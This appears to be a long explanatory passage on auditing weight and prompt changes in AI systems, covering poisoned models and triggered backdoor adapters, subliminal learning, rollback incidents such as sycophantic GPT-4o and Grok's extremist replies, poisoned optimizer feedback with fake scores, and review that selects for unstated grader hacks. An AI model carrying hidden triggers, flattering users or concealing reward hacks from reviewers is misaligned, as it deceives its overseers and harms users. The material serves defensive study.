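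Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, measure these skills on 42 tasks, with networks ranging from about 2,000 weights to 7 billion. In the reading tasks, an AI agent may do calculations on the weights but may not run the network. It has to name a game, for example, or recover the concept that fine-tuning taught a model from the difference in weights. In the repair tasks, it has to fix a fault by editing weights. The score for a task is

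$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-\alpha D}\,(1 - 0.1\,u)\,(1 - 0.1\,e)$$

where $S^{+}$ is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, or its accuracy in a reading task. $D$ is the damage to the network's other abilities, $u$ the size of the edit, and $e$ the share of the allowed test runs that the agent used. The constant $\alpha$ is about 2.23, so a loss of ten points elsewhere reduces the score by a fifth. These are the average scores:

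| Model | Reading (10 tasks) | Repair (13 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.93 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The scores are lower bounds, because an automatic check gives zero to any run that looks like cheating until a person has reviewed it. GPT-6.1-sol skipped four repair tasks on which the other models mostly scored zero, which inflates its average. The high reading scores come from a mixture of tasks, and naming a small network's game is very different from auditing a chat assistant. Repair is clearly harder. When the task was to fix a language model, no agent came close to matching a solution fitted by ordinary training. The agents were also bad at recognizing impossible repairs, and the Claude models scored about as well as random guessing on those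 tasks.

### Networks that translate back into code

Some networks can be read accurately from their weights alone. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, Astra again to translate those weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. They also revealed that the network's moves don't depend on the bricks, a limitation that wasn't obvious from watching the game.

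This was possible because the network was a program to begin with. Astra had planned a strategy (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and encoded each step in particular units. It used only about 4% of the 20,486 available weights, and those in the deciding units were in the hundreds. In a simplified version, a unit might compute

$$\tanh\big(400\,(a - b)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so this unit can only output −1, 0 or 1. A reader can replace it with an "if" statement without losing anything.

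A trained network has no such switches. In one that learned to play by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights were in use, with a median size of 0.08. A unit adds up hundreds of small contributions and outputs a value like 0.37. The next layer combines 32 of these values, and the choice of move can depend on small differences between them. An exact translation into Python would be the same arithmetic written out line by line. A short description has to leave something out, and someone then has to check whether that part matters.

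Developers can replace trained networks with written ones, it seems, only for tasks that people could program anyway. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the network got 50% of the test images right on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%. In the shop, Astra could probably encode the 100-dollar limit as a few large weights, but `check_tool_call` already enforces it in ordinary code. Talking to an upset customer is hard to program, as recognizing digits is, so a written network would probably do it poorly.

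### Noticing a change and saying what it is

The Turing Institute researchers also tried the sort of audit that would matter most for safety. They gave Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, with no way to run code, and told it that one of them was poisoned. The models were small by current standards, with 190 million weights each. The poisoned one had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They ran similar tests with pairs of adapters for a larger model, where a malicious adapter made the model lie or run a scam, and a harmless one merely changed its manner of speaking:

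| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter with a malicious personality | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter whose bad behavior needs a trigger | 30 of 64 |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability. The chance of guessing at least 23 out of 32 is only about 1%. However, the 32 runs used just two malicious and two harmless personalities, which make four different pairs, so they are weaker evidence about new adapters than 32 different pairs would be. The shop's adapter, which behaves badly only when a customer makes a threat, is most like the case in the last row, where Astra did no better than chance.

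Astra did not find the trigger or describe what the poisoned or malicious version did in any of these tests. It reached its ten correct verdicts by noticing that a few rare tokens showed signs of training in only one of the models, and mistakenly concluding that they were the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Poison that produced ordinary sentences might not have left this clue. The model poisoned afterwards was harder to spot because it differed from the clean one only by small changes spread over all its weights, and most fine-tuning produces the same pattern.

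The other methods are also weak at identifying the conditions that trigger a behavior. Goel and colleagues retrained their adapter to report the three-digit code that triggered each hidden behavior instead of the behavior's topic. It gave the right code in 0 of 100 cases on each of five models. They tentatively suggest that a model only has to start showing a behavior to report it, but to report the trigger it has to work out the code from the mechanism that detects it. Similarly, anyone who reads a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy can see what happens after the right password is entered, but not what the password is.

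Shenoy and colleagues saw something similar in nine models trained to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. With the introspection adapter, their procedure identified the models' willingness to obey harmful requests in 58% of runs, but the models never mentioned the cipher. In the training data, the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which the models did not learn to write.

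Part of the difference is how much information each answer requires. Choosing between two models takes one bit, while naming a three-digit code takes about ten. The shop's optimized prompt states the full exception and its condition in one sentence, but an auditor examining the adapter with current tools might at best learn that the assistant is sometimes too generous.

That would still be worth knowing, because the auditor could hold back the release, run more tickets with large claims, and vary the customer's tone, language and complaints until they found the condition. Fitting a prompt to the fine-tuned model's behavior could speed up this search. But the auditor would have to guess that the variations should include a threatening customer, just as someone testing the assistant without access to its weights would.

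## Describing a weight change by fitting a prompt to it

An auditor who can't read an adapter can look for a prompt that would have had much the same effect. Instead of changing the weights to fit the training data, as fine-tuning does, the auditor keeps the original weights $\theta_0$ and searches for the system prompt $s$ that makes the answers in the data most probable. For $n$ queries $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, this means minimizing the average loss

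$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

If the search succeeds, it produces a readable description of what the data teach. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), mostly on data whose effect nobody can discover by reading them.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait. In the standard experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt that tells it to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "796, 689, 494", and discard any answer that isn't a properly formatted list. Then they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining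 answers. The student may then say that its favorite animal is the cat. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a typical reply.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, with a preference for cats transferring best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and that it disappears when all the weights are trained. It also depends on the student's system prompt. One student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but in only 0.9% with a prompt that called it Qwen, so an auditor who tested it only with the Qwen prompt would have missed the preference.

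In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a single steering vector. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, hardly any of the preference reached the student. If a single vector could not reproduce a prompt's effect, that effect generally did not transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why a student based on another model usually doesn't pick up the trait.

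### Why the numbers point to one prompt

Suppose a model would normally continue a list with 3 or 7 equally often, and the cat prompt raises the probability of 7 to 0.6. A single answer is almost no evidence of the prompt. But the average loss is 0.673 with the cat prompt and 0.693 without it. Over 10,000 answers the difference adds up to about 200, which makes the whole dataset roughly $10^{87}$ times more probable under the cat prompt.

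Hu, Koyejo and Potts show that this holds in general. Call the teacher's prompt $s^*$. Adding and subtracting $\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s^*)$ inside the expected loss splits it into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(s)] = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are even to someone who knows its prompt. It is 0.673 in the example and doesn't depend on $s$. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using the wrong prompt. It is never negative, and it is zero for $s = s^*$, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss than the teacher's own.

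Another prompt could still tie with it if both gave every answer exactly the same probability. To rule this out, Hu, Koyejo and Potts take a theorem about final activations from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) and extend it to output probabilities. A standard language model is a smooth function of its weights, and two different prompts can produce identical final activations only for a set of weights with probability zero. Random initialization almost surely avoids that set, and a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps never leads into it.

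The proof assumes weights are real numbers, whereas computers round them. It also assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled from the teacher's full distribution. The experiments used 10,000 filtered answers per dataset, and their sampling settings often excluded unlikely tokens.

Even under ideal conditions, the theorem applies only to the exact minimum of the loss. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so a practical search will have to settle for a prompt with nearly the lowest loss. That prompt may not be similar in meaning to the teacher's, and could be an unreadable string like the "evil twins" of ordinary prompts.

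### SALVE

Hu, Koyejo and Potts call their search method SALVE, for Search-Aided Latent Verbalization. It trains a soft prompt and then gets the model to put it into words:

1. It trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt, with the weights frozen, to minimize the loss on the dataset.
2. It asks the same model, with the soft prompt still in place, to repeat its system prompt. The model often responds with something generic such as "You are a helpful assistant", so one request isn't enough.
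3. It builds the text one sentence at a time by beam search, which keeps several partial prompts in play. In each round, the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE tries each extended prompt as an ordinary system prompt on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.
4. After 12 rounds, it returns the prompt with the lowest loss so far, which may be an unfinished one.

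The second step relies on an ability that researchers don't understand well. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained the vector for a new word in Gemma so that requests containing the word led to one-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on one of Google's Gemini models, although no English speaker would use the word that way. SALVE's beam search likewise tests whether a description works, but a description can pass that test even if a person would understand it differently from the model.

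The comparison with other methods covered four animals, with five runs each. The last column shows how often the original model named the target animal as its favorite when given the recovered prompt. Surprise per token measures fluency, and lower numbers mean more natural text.

| Prompt | Loss on new data | Surprise per token | Runs naming the animal | Preference for the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
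| Teacher's own | 0.410 | 2.80 | – | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | – | – | 4% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.441 | 2.89 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 2.34 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 12.93 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| PGD | 0.461 | 13.58 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 9.45 | 0 of 20 | 6% |
| GCG with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 4.38 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
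| OPRO | 0.551 | 5.29 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GBDA with fluency penalty | 0.558 | 4.72 | 0 of 20 | 8% |

OPRO, with GPT-5.4-mini as its optimizer model, wrote readable prompts such as "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver", which fit the data worse than no prompt. The optimizer model had access to the training examples and the scores of earlier prompts, but nothing in the numbers suggested an animal.

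GCG, GBDA and PGD, which use gradients to search for tokens, found prompts that captured real patterns in the data but were gibberish. One GCG prompt for the cat data begins "-as fungal NK Willow school". Without a penalty for unnatural text, GCG closed 47% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the teacher's prompt, and GBDA closed 63%. With the penalty, GCG closed only 5%, and GBDA did worse than no prompt.

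LARGO, the method that SALVE builds on, also has the model describe a soft prompt, but it takes only one description per round and uses it to start the next soft prompt. One of its attempts on the owl data expressed a passion for "Bumblebee like birds". LARGO's average loss was almost the same as GBDA's, but its prompts produced the animal preference in 38% of answers, compared with 9% for GBDA's. A prompt can therefore fit the training data fairly well and still poorly predict how the fine-tuned model will behave on other questions.

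The beam search made little difference here. Without it, the best of many complete descriptions named the animal just as often, so most of SALVE's success came from putting the soft prompt into words and trying many wordings.

The other methods did much better when the trait was visible. In another test, the prompt told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7. OPRO recovered the digits in all five runs and GCG in four, though GCG's prompts were still garbled. The bad-review exception in the shop's training conversations would also be visible to someone who read the right conversations, so an ordinary optimizer model might describe it without a soft prompt.

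### Traits the student never learned

SALVE uses the training data and not the fine-tuned weights, so it can describe a trait that the student doesn't have. With the usual training recipe, two Llama models hardly changed their stated preferences, but SALVE still reliably recovered prompts that named their teachers' animals.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts suspected that the recipe made it hard for these students to learn what was in the data. They added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, during both training and testing, to give the weight update more places to store something like an instruction. In another test, they trained only the token embeddings. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and made it appear in the Llama models. The embedding training did not use LoRA, so its result also suggests that Nief and colleagues go too far in calling subliminal learning a LoRA artifact.

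An auditor can therefore use the recovered prompt as a warning about what a dataset could teach, even before anyone trains on the data. This is an advantage over methods that need the finished model. But the auditor still has to test a particular model to find out whether it has learned the trait.

### Mixed, steered and selected data

Real training sets combine data from many sources. Hu, Koyejo and Potts replaced growing shares of the animal-loving teachers' numbers with random numbers or numbers from an unbiased model. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the data began to change the student's preference. This is encouraging, but the added data were also lists of numbers, and ordinary training data vary far more.

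SALVE did much worse when the teacher's bias didn't come from a prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) gave the teacher its bias by adding a trained steering vector to its activations, and found that part of this vector carries over into the student. On data from such teachers, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In 36 others, the beam search tried a prompt that named the animal but chose a different one that fit the numbers better. No text prompt had produced these data, so the best available description could easily be a generic one.

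Even the count of 22 is generous, because a prompt passed if it contained the animal's name. One prompt that passed for "dog" was a request for a sentence using the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play", which an auditor could equally have read as showing a preference for cats. The beam search did help in this harder setting, since keeping the best complete description instead succeeded in only 9 of 108 runs.

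The most realistic test used preference data, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. Nobody wrote these responses to transmit a trait. For each pair, the researchers measured how much a system prompt telling a model to be extremely sycophantic increased its preference for the response already marked as better. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 740,000, then repeated the process with a prompt for an evil AI that wants to harm humans. Training on either selection strengthened the intended trait in all five student models, including four unrelated to the model that scored the pairs.

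To test how useful the recovered prompts were, Hu, Koyejo and Potts had Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and make five predictions about how the training would change a model's behavior. A second call to the same model judged whether any prediction matched the trait. Averaged over ten attempts, the score was 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.75 for misalignment, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 without beam search. This test is close to the earlier definition of legibility as help with prediction, except that the judge compared the predictions with the intended trait rather than each student's actual answers.

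Prompts from randomly chosen preference data scored zero, except for an empty prompt, which scored 0.4 for sycophancy. An auditor with five guesses may well include sycophancy without any evidence for it, so a correct prediction of sycophancy is less informative than a correct prediction of misalignment.

Results also varied between runs on the same data. Two prompts that SALVE recovered for one model from the sycophancy data scored 1.0 and 0.9, but another told the model to be mean and scored 0. An auditor who ran the search only once could have concluded that the data encouraged meanness, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy.

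SALVE also showed some promise against an attack that hides harmful training data in a cipher. The attacker first teaches a model the cipher with harmless examples, then trains it on encoded examples of harmful answers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested two models with four ciphers each and ran SALVE four times per combination. In every combination, at least one recovered prompt referred to harmful activity or openly asked for it. But many of the prompts for one model, Gemma, were promises to refuse harmful requests. The researchers think Gemma's safety training influenced how it described the soft prompt. A reader of those prompts might notice that something was wrong but think the model had become more likely to refuse harmful requests.

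### What a prompt leaves out

Some weight changes contain too much information to describe in a prompt. SALVE's prompts have at most 256 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a prompt carries at most about 4,400 bits. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant to remember which of 16 warehouses holds each of 10,000 products, with no pattern to the assignments. That takes 40,000 bits, which an adapter could store but one of these prompts could not.

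Longer prompts have limits too. Yu and colleagues proved that, for some sets of questions, no fixed model can be made to give every possible set of answers by changing a text prompt of reasonable length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a model can take in only a limited amount of new information through prompt tuning, however long the prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which task, among those covered by its training, the model is facing. On this view, some new tasks require a change to the weights because no prompt is enough.

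A more immediate problem for the shop is that the search may leave out a sentence about bad reviews even though the prompt has room for it. Suppose threats occur in 2% of the training conversations, and the sentence would lower the loss by 0.5 on each of those. Its average benefit is then 0.01, so a bland sentence about tone that lowers the loss by 0.02 on every conversation would score better. A scoring sample of 256 conversations would also contain only about five threats. Hu, Koyejo and Potts acknowledge that a recovered prompt may reflect only the most salient effects of a dataset, and they suggest dividing the data into parts and fitting a separate prompt to each. This should work well if one part contains mostly large refunds, but someone has to think of dividing the data that way.

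Another option is to analyze whatever the prompt fails to explain, as proposed for the gap between GEPA and reinforcement learning. The measurements in Blank and colleagues suggest how this could work. Let $v_{\text{ft}}$ be the average shift in the model's activations caused by fine-tuning, and $v_s$ the average shift caused by adding the recovered prompt to the original model. The part of the change that points in a different direction from the prompt's effect is

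$$r = v_{\text{ft}} - \frac{v_{\text{ft}} \cdot v_s}{\lVert v_s \rVert^2}\, v_s$$

If the cosine similarity between the two shifts is 0.8, $r$ is still 60% as long as $v_{\text{ft}}$. An auditor could analyze $r$ with a sparse autoencoder, add any recognizable topic to the prompt and measure again.

This is still only a proposal, and an average shift can miss a great deal. When Blank and colleagues replaced the student's activations along its own learned direction with those of the original model, only a little over half of the trait-related behavior went away, even though the trait was a simple, constant preference. As with the earlier comparisons of activations, an exception that applies only to threatening customers would barely affect the average.

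### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

Developers sometimes want to do the reverse and turn a prompt into a weight update, for example to save the running cost of a long prompt. The usual method is context distillation, which trains a model to imitate, without the prompt, the answers it gives with the prompt. Subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a special case in which the training queries are unrelated to the prompt.

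This should make developers careful about which prompt they distill. If the shop distilled its prompt before removing the bad-review exception, some of the exception's influence might still reach the weights, even if the shop deleted every conversation that contained a threat. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a general lean toward generosity would be more likely to transfer than the precise rule, because a single steering vector can represent the lean more easily.

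Models can now also write a prompt's effect into weights directly. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four frontier models access to a small Qwen model and 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. The frontier models had to edit Qwen's weights, without using gradients, so that Qwen could do the task without seeing any examples. In most runs, the frontier models measured how the examples shifted Qwen's activations and wrote that shift into the weights. The sparsest edits put the shift into a few units that became active only when the input had the expected format.

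Across six tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's finished edits averaged 88.5% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model with the examples in its prompt and 88.0% for context distillation. A typical edit changed about 8,500 of the model's 494 million weights. The frontier models had an advantage because they already knew the tasks and made up extra examples.

The edits did not work as well when the wording changed. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the input as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% with Fable's edits but stayed at 89% with the examples in the prompt. In a separate test, they showed the editing model the four wordings it would be scored on. Average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, still ten points below the prompted model, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights. Someone who read only the 16 examples could have predicted the prompted model's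 behavior fairly well, but would have badly overestimated the edited model's accuracy on other wordings.

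## Reviewing, editing and rolling back changes

Suppose the auditor finds the bad-review exception after the assistant has overpaid 30 customers. The shop could restore last month's version, or remove the exception and keep the other improvements. It also has to deal with the overpayments. A text prompt has a large advantage over weights for removing one behavior, a small one for restoring an old version, and none for recovering the money.

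### Restoring an earlier version

The shop can restore weights as exactly as text if it kept the old version, and a fingerprint computed from the file's contents will confirm that the restored copy is identical. It needs the saved file because subtracting a merged adapter from a model recovers the original weights only up to rounding errors. A 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is cheap to store, though a prompt takes only a few kilobytes.

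A shop that rents its model from a provider can't save a copy of the model. If the provider withdraws it, the shop can restore last year's prompt exactly and still get a different assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm but not all of it. Restoring the previous model was slower. It began on Monday and took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

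Restoring the old model also meant losing any improvements in the new one. The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably favored agreeable answers and weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

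Outsiders looked for the cause in the system prompt because they could read it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as a remedy, so a difference between the two versions doesn't show that the old prompt caused the flattery.

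### Removing one behavior

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that a change to the code running the bot had added outdated instructions to its input. xAI removed instructions one after another to see which ones mattered, and blamed three. These were to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

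A reviewer might well have flagged the instruction about offending people. By xAI's account, the other two led Grok to go along with whatever extremist views were already in the thread, but they would fit in almost any social media bot's prompt, so reading alone would probably not have been enough to find them. Because each was a separate sentence, xAI could delete the instructions one by one and see what changed without retraining anything, whereas an adapter has no comparable parts to delete.

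In 2026, Anthropic investigated weeks of complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of the problem to an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from the instruction. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction lowered two models' scores by 3%. The company reverted it four days after release.

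Effects this small are expensive to find. Suppose a prompt passes 80% of its test tasks, and the tester wants a drop of three percentage points to stand out by two standard errors. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.015^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

Testing a 40-line prompt this way would take about 57,000 runs. Using the same tasks for every version would reduce this number. But Anthropic says the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes, and a tester looking for combinations would have 780 pairs of lines to consider.

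Editing a prompt can also fail, as when remnants of a hack survived Biddulph and Carroll's sanitization. But editing weights is worse. AI agents were poor at repairing weights in *WeightBench*, and even a company that can retrain its own model may struggle to remove an unwanted behavior.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage this personality's playful style had favored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that prompt.

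OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. So OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. For users who want the goblins back, it also published a command that deletes every line of the instructions containing the word.

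The engineers could remove the instruction with a text search, but they couldn't remove the habit it was suppressing. Deleting the Nerdy prompt had not removed the habit either, because training had already carried the prompt's effect into the weights. A prompt change is reversible only if no model has been trained on the outputs it produced.

### Effects that have left the system

A week after Grok's antisemitic posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had already deleted the harmful instructions, but their results were still on the internet, where Grok could read them. To counter this, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity, and later extended it with the words "even when asked".

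The goblins spread in a similar way, through training data. Earlier models wrote some of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and many of their examples mentioned goblins or gremlins. Agents with a memory are also harder to roll back. By August 2026, according to Razzhigaev and colleagues, the agent Hope had dealt with about 3,600 people, handled 222,474 public messages and built up 227 megabytes of memory files. An operator who restored last month's code would still have to decide what to do about this month's memories, and couldn't take back any of the messages.

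Whether the exception was in a prompt or an adapter, the shop has to find the overpaid claims, decide whether to ask for the money back, and keep those conversations out of future training data. It can do this quickly only if it recorded which version of the assistant handled each ticket.

### Changes that nobody reviewed

A prompt that is easy to revert is also easy to change. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, X users noticed a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a new employee and said the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. He saw this as the system working as it should, because the prompts were open.

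On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. and had circumvented the review process. xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts on GitHub.

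These measures did not prevent the July incident, which came less than two months later. A code change introduced the instructions, so someone who checked only the prompt file would have seen nothing new. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the sentence about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

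Other companies published less. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were not transparent about the prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its chat products and had committed to logging changes, but it left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

Training a new model takes more time and more people than editing a sentence in a prompt, so people have more chances to object. But OpenAI still released a sycophantic GPT-4o update after automatic evaluations, expert testing and a trial with a small number of users. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the good test results.

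Nor did reverting quickly always help, because it often took much longer to find the problem or to decide that it was one:

| Change | Where it was stored | Time until the company reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | About 5 days |
| Outdated Grok instructions, July 2025 | Code that adds text to the prompt | 16 hours |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | A setting | 34 days |
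| Bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Code | 15 days |
| Word limits in Claude Code, April 2026 | System prompt | 4 days |

In Grok's case, the 16 hours ended when xAI switched the bot off. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, trading some quality for speed. It announced the change to users and reversed it after they complained. The bug is more worrying for anyone who relies on readable code. After an hour's pause in a session, the program should have cleared old reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every turn. Anthropic says the change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as tests, and it took more than a week to find the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when the company later gave it the faulty change and the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

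### Poisoned feedback

An attacker may be able to change an optimized prompt without access to the prompt, the model or the optimizer. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, assume only that the attacker can send queries that end up in the data used to optimize the prompt, or can tamper with the scores that guide the optimization. This is a realistic worry for a company that optimizes its prompts on customers' conversations, especially if privacy rules stop its staff from reading them.

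They started with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and ran the optimizer TextGrad for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both optimizer and executor model. The practice data were harmful requests. After each step they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfilled. It was 7 to 8% at the start. The table shows how far the highest rate in each run was above the starting rate:

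| What the attacker or the company did | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | +0.18 |
| Attacker replaces the score with a measure of harm | +0.48 |
| Attacker adds fake scores to the requests | +0.23 |
| Fake scores, and the company scores for correctness | +0.48 |
| Fake scores, but only 10% of requests come from the harmful set | +0.10 |
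| Fake scores, with the highlighting defense | +0.07 |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the optimizer received helpfulness scores. After the first batch, it wrote a prompt that put safety first, apparently because the scoring model also rewarded harmlessness. Correctness scores did not have this side effect. A company can therefore weaken its own assistant by choosing a narrower score, without any tampering by the attacker.

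To fake the scores, the attacker ends each request with a line that looks like feedback, with a 10 if the model is likely to give a harmful answer and a 0 if it isn't. The optimizer model reads the requests together with the real scores and mistakes the fake scores for real ones. In the shop, a customer could end a complaint with a made-up top rating. The highlighting defense puts markers around each request to show the optimizer model where the customer's text ends. It reduced the effect from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score.

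These figures are for the worst of 50 prompts, and a company that stopped at another step would usually have ended up with a safer one. The attacked prompts were also easy to recognize. One instructed the model to ignore its internal safety protocols, and another to minimize refusals. A reviewer could have rejected either after one reading, without having seen the poisoned requests, whereas someone who received an adapter trained on the same bad scores would have had to test it to discover the change. But nobody was rejecting prompts for their content, so the search didn't favor prompts that concealed harmful instructions.

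### What happens when reviewers reject stated hacks

Once a reviewer does reject such prompts, openness becomes a disadvantage. Suppose the shop runs its prompt search many times while the grader still has its bug. Most runs find the hack and say so, some find it and convey it through examples or suggestive vocabulary, and a few don't find it. With invented but plausible rates of approval, review changes the mixture like this:

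| Prompt | Share of runs | Reviewer approves | Share of approved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hack | 20% | 100% | 56% |
| States the hack | 70% | 10% | 19% |
| Hacks without stating it | 10% | 90% | 25% |

Review reduces the share of prompts that hack from 80% to 44%. But the share of hacks that are unstated rises from one in eight to more than half.

The shop will also want the highest-scoring prompt, and the hack raises the score. Each run has a 16% chance of producing a hacking prompt that the reviewer approves. If the shop makes ten runs and deploys the best-scoring approved prompt, the probability that it deploys a hack is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or 83%. That is slightly worse than deploying the prompt from a single run without review. This can happen even if the optimizer model only varies its wording and doesn't intend the result, because the reviewer and the grader select which prompt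 is deployed.

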